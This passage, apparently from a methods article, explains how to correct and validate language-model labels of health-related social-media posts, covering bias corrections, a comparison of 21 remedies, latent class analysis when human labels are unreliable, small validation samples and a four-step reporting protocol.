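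Confidence-driven inference, from Gligorić and colleagues, has people label more of the posts that the model is likely to have mislabeled. The method finds these posts by asking the model for its confidence in each label, then using the first human labels to train a second program that predicts errors from that confidence. The final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling and weights the model's labels, as w does above, to make the result as precise as possible.

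Both methods can remove the bias from a comparison, but the corrected result is imprecise when people label only a small sample. Suppose the researcher splits the 10,000 posts into two equal groups and has people label 200 in each. For the neutral prompt, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 4 points with the correction and about 1 point without it. A corrected difference of less than 8 points will therefore usually not be significant. A real difference of 5 points would look significant before the correction, but usually not after it.

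### A test of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off in their data. They tested 21 remedies, combining three ways to choose posts for human labelling, three ways to use the human labels, and three ways to choose the model. The researcher could use the human labels alone, substitute them for the model's labels on the sampled posts, or use them in a statistical correction. Only the last two need a model, so there are 21 remedies rather than 27.

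Substitution hardly reduced false positives, leaving the rate at 30% to 38%, because uncorrected model labels still far outnumbered the human ones. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5%, and using the human labels alone lowered it to around 10%. Design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably. But confidence-driven inference and design-based supervised learning missed real effects more often than substitution did, by up to 60 percentage points.

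Much of that rise comes from using a margin of error that reflects the actual uncertainty. Substitution finds more real effects partly because it finds more effects overall, including false ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest it for studies where missing an effect is the greater danger, such as replications. But it produces false positives for around a third of null hypotheses, so it seems a poor basis for any published health finding.

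The method researchers used to pick posts for human labelling made little difference, so simple random sampling is good enough. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the share of wrong conclusions by about 4 percentage points.

The most surprising result is that 1,000 human labels alone did better on average than any remedy that used a model, leading to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. In the worked example above, by contrast, adding the model's labels helped. One likely reason is that many of the tasks involved rare labels, for which a model's false alarms add more noise than information. Some datasets were also small. In a dataset of 1,800 texts, 1,000 human labels cover more than half the texts, whereas a health researcher with millions of posts would have labelled only a tiny part. The result is a good reason to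 spend money on human labels first, but it doesn't show that a model adds nothing to a large project.

### When the human labels are wrong too

All these corrections assume that the human labels are right. Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, studied a case where they plainly were not. Five crowd workers labelled 801 Canadian tweets as supporting, opposing or neutral towards public health measures such as masks and vaccination. Their agreement was only 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. When similar workers judged whether a tweet was about vaccination, agreement was 0.91.

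Epidemiologists face the same problem when they evaluate a medical test without a perfect test to compare it with. Latent class analysis treats the true answer as unknown and estimates the sensitivity and specificity of every test from the patterns in their results. Here the tests were the five workers, GPT-4o mini and an older sentiment model. Seven labellers can produce 128 patterns of yes and no, and the tweets came from two periods in which different shares of tweets were likely to oppose the measures. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues therefore had 254 independent pieces of information to estimate 108 unknowns.

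For tweets opposing the measures, GPT-4o mini had an estimated sensitivity of 0.63 and specificity of 0.84. Most of the workers had slightly lower sensitivity, between 0.54 and 0.61, but all had much higher specificity, from 0.94 to 1.00. Using the workers' labels as the standard would therefore have counted some of the model's correct labels as false alarms.

It would also bias the correction. Suppose 30% of tweets really oppose the measures, and the researcher relies on one worker with a sensitivity of 0.58 and a specificity of 0.97. That worker would label 19.5% of the tweets as opposed. The correction would then move every prompt's percentage to 19.5% on average, so the corrected estimates would agree with each other but be more than 10 points too low.

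The latent class estimates are rough. GPT-4o mini labelled 24% of the tweets as opposed to the measures. Its estimated error rates imply a true share of about 18%, while its published accuracy and precision imply about 30%. The older model's figures fit even less well. It flagged only 7% of the tweets, and its specificity of 0.93 would produce about that many false alarms if nobody opposed the measures. Researchers should be wary of using these error rates to correct a percentage.

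The method also can't distinguish a shared mistake from the truth unless the researcher models the dependence between labellers. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues allowed for this dependence because all seven labellers read the same words. But if most of them took a sarcastic tweet literally, the analysis could still favour the literal reading. This matters even more for misinformation, because agreement among non-experts can't establish what the medical evidence shows. For those labels, it would be safer to have experts discuss the disputed posts and to report how the corrected percentage changes if the disputes are resolved the other way.

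### What 50 validation items can show

Many projects validate their labels on a sample too small for a useful correction. In the TikTok breast cancer study, Jamie and colleagues had human labels for only 50 videos. GPT-5.4-nano's three misses and three false alarms cancel out, so the correction to the overall misinformation rate of 21.8% would be zero. But even if the 50 videos were a random sample, that correction would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from about 12% to 31%.

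The error rates are just as uncertain. The model caught 16 of 19 misinformation videos, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 94%. It wrongly flagged 3 of 31 harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 3% to 25%.

The false-alarm rate is critical for the clinical searches, where the model flagged only 6% to 7% of the cancer-related results. If it had wrongly flagged 10% of harmless videos there, as it did in the validation sample, false alarms alone would have exceeded that share. The true rate for clinical searches must be lower, but Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 50 videos across six kinds of search is too small to estimate error rates for each kind.

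The main conclusion still holds despite this. The reported rates were 54% in alternative-medicine searches and 6% in clinical ones. For the true rate to be 20% in both, the model would have to make implausibly large errors, missing over two thirds of the misinformation in the clinical results and wrongly flagging more than 40% of the harmless alternative-medicine results.

The size of the gap is much less certain. The study reports that alternative-medicine searches returned 8.6 times as much misinformation. If the model caught 84% of misinformation and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless videos (its false-alarm rate) for both kinds of search, the true ratio would be about 15. Estimating a false-alarm rate near 10% to within 5 points takes about 140 harmless videos for each kind of search.

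### A reporting protocol

Such checks are far from routine. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models and found that 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions. Of those, 48 ignored validation. The following steps would let readers judge how far a finding depends on the prompt:

1. Fix the prompts, the models and the statistical test in advance, and register them publicly before labelling the full dataset. The list should include every prompt variant, how the software will read the answers, and which comparison matters most. This stops a researcher from choosing a prompt because of the result it gives, even unintentionally. The cost is flexibility. The researcher needs a separate set of posts for developing the prompts, and if a prompt turns out to have a fault later, they have to report the change and the original result.

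2. Report the result under every registered variant, with its size and margin of error. Showing that a finding holds under a second prompt isn't enough. Even with the seven strongest models, Baumann and colleagues could find a false positive that held under at least two prompts of the same model for 59% of the null hypotheses. Each extra variant adds the cost of another full set of labels, but this is often affordable. Their own bill for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was about $520 for 145,277 texts with several prompts each. For millions of posts, a researcher could run the main prompt on everything and the variants on a random sample of 10,000. A prompt stability score is a useful addition, but it doesn't replace the results themselves, and neither does a majority vote among models.

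3. Have people label a random sample from each group that the study compares, and publish the corrected result beside the uncorrected one. This is the only step here that can detect errors related to the groups. Törnberg adds that it must happen after the prompt is final, because a prompt adjusted to fit the validation posts will look better than it is. He also recommends separate validation for different languages, and for posts from before and after the end of the model's training data. The second check matters for any before-and-after comparison, since a model may recognise old rumours better than new ones. This is the most expensive step. At a minute per post, two coders need about 13 hours for 400 posts, and a comparison of two groups needs twice that, plus time to settle disagreements.

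4. Archive the model version, the settings, the full prompts and every raw answer. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result in a later study comes from the posts, the wording or an update to the model. Keeping the answers costs almost nothing. Keeping the model itself is possible only if the researcher can download it, and that may mean buying or renting hardware and accepting a less accurate model than the best commercial one. If the provider withdraws a commercial model, the saved answers still let others repeat the statistical analysis and apply a new correction, but not test another prompt. Privacy rules may also prevent the researcher from publishing the posts, in which case they can release the human and model labels with anonymous post numbers and group membership, which is enough to recalculate the corrected comparison.
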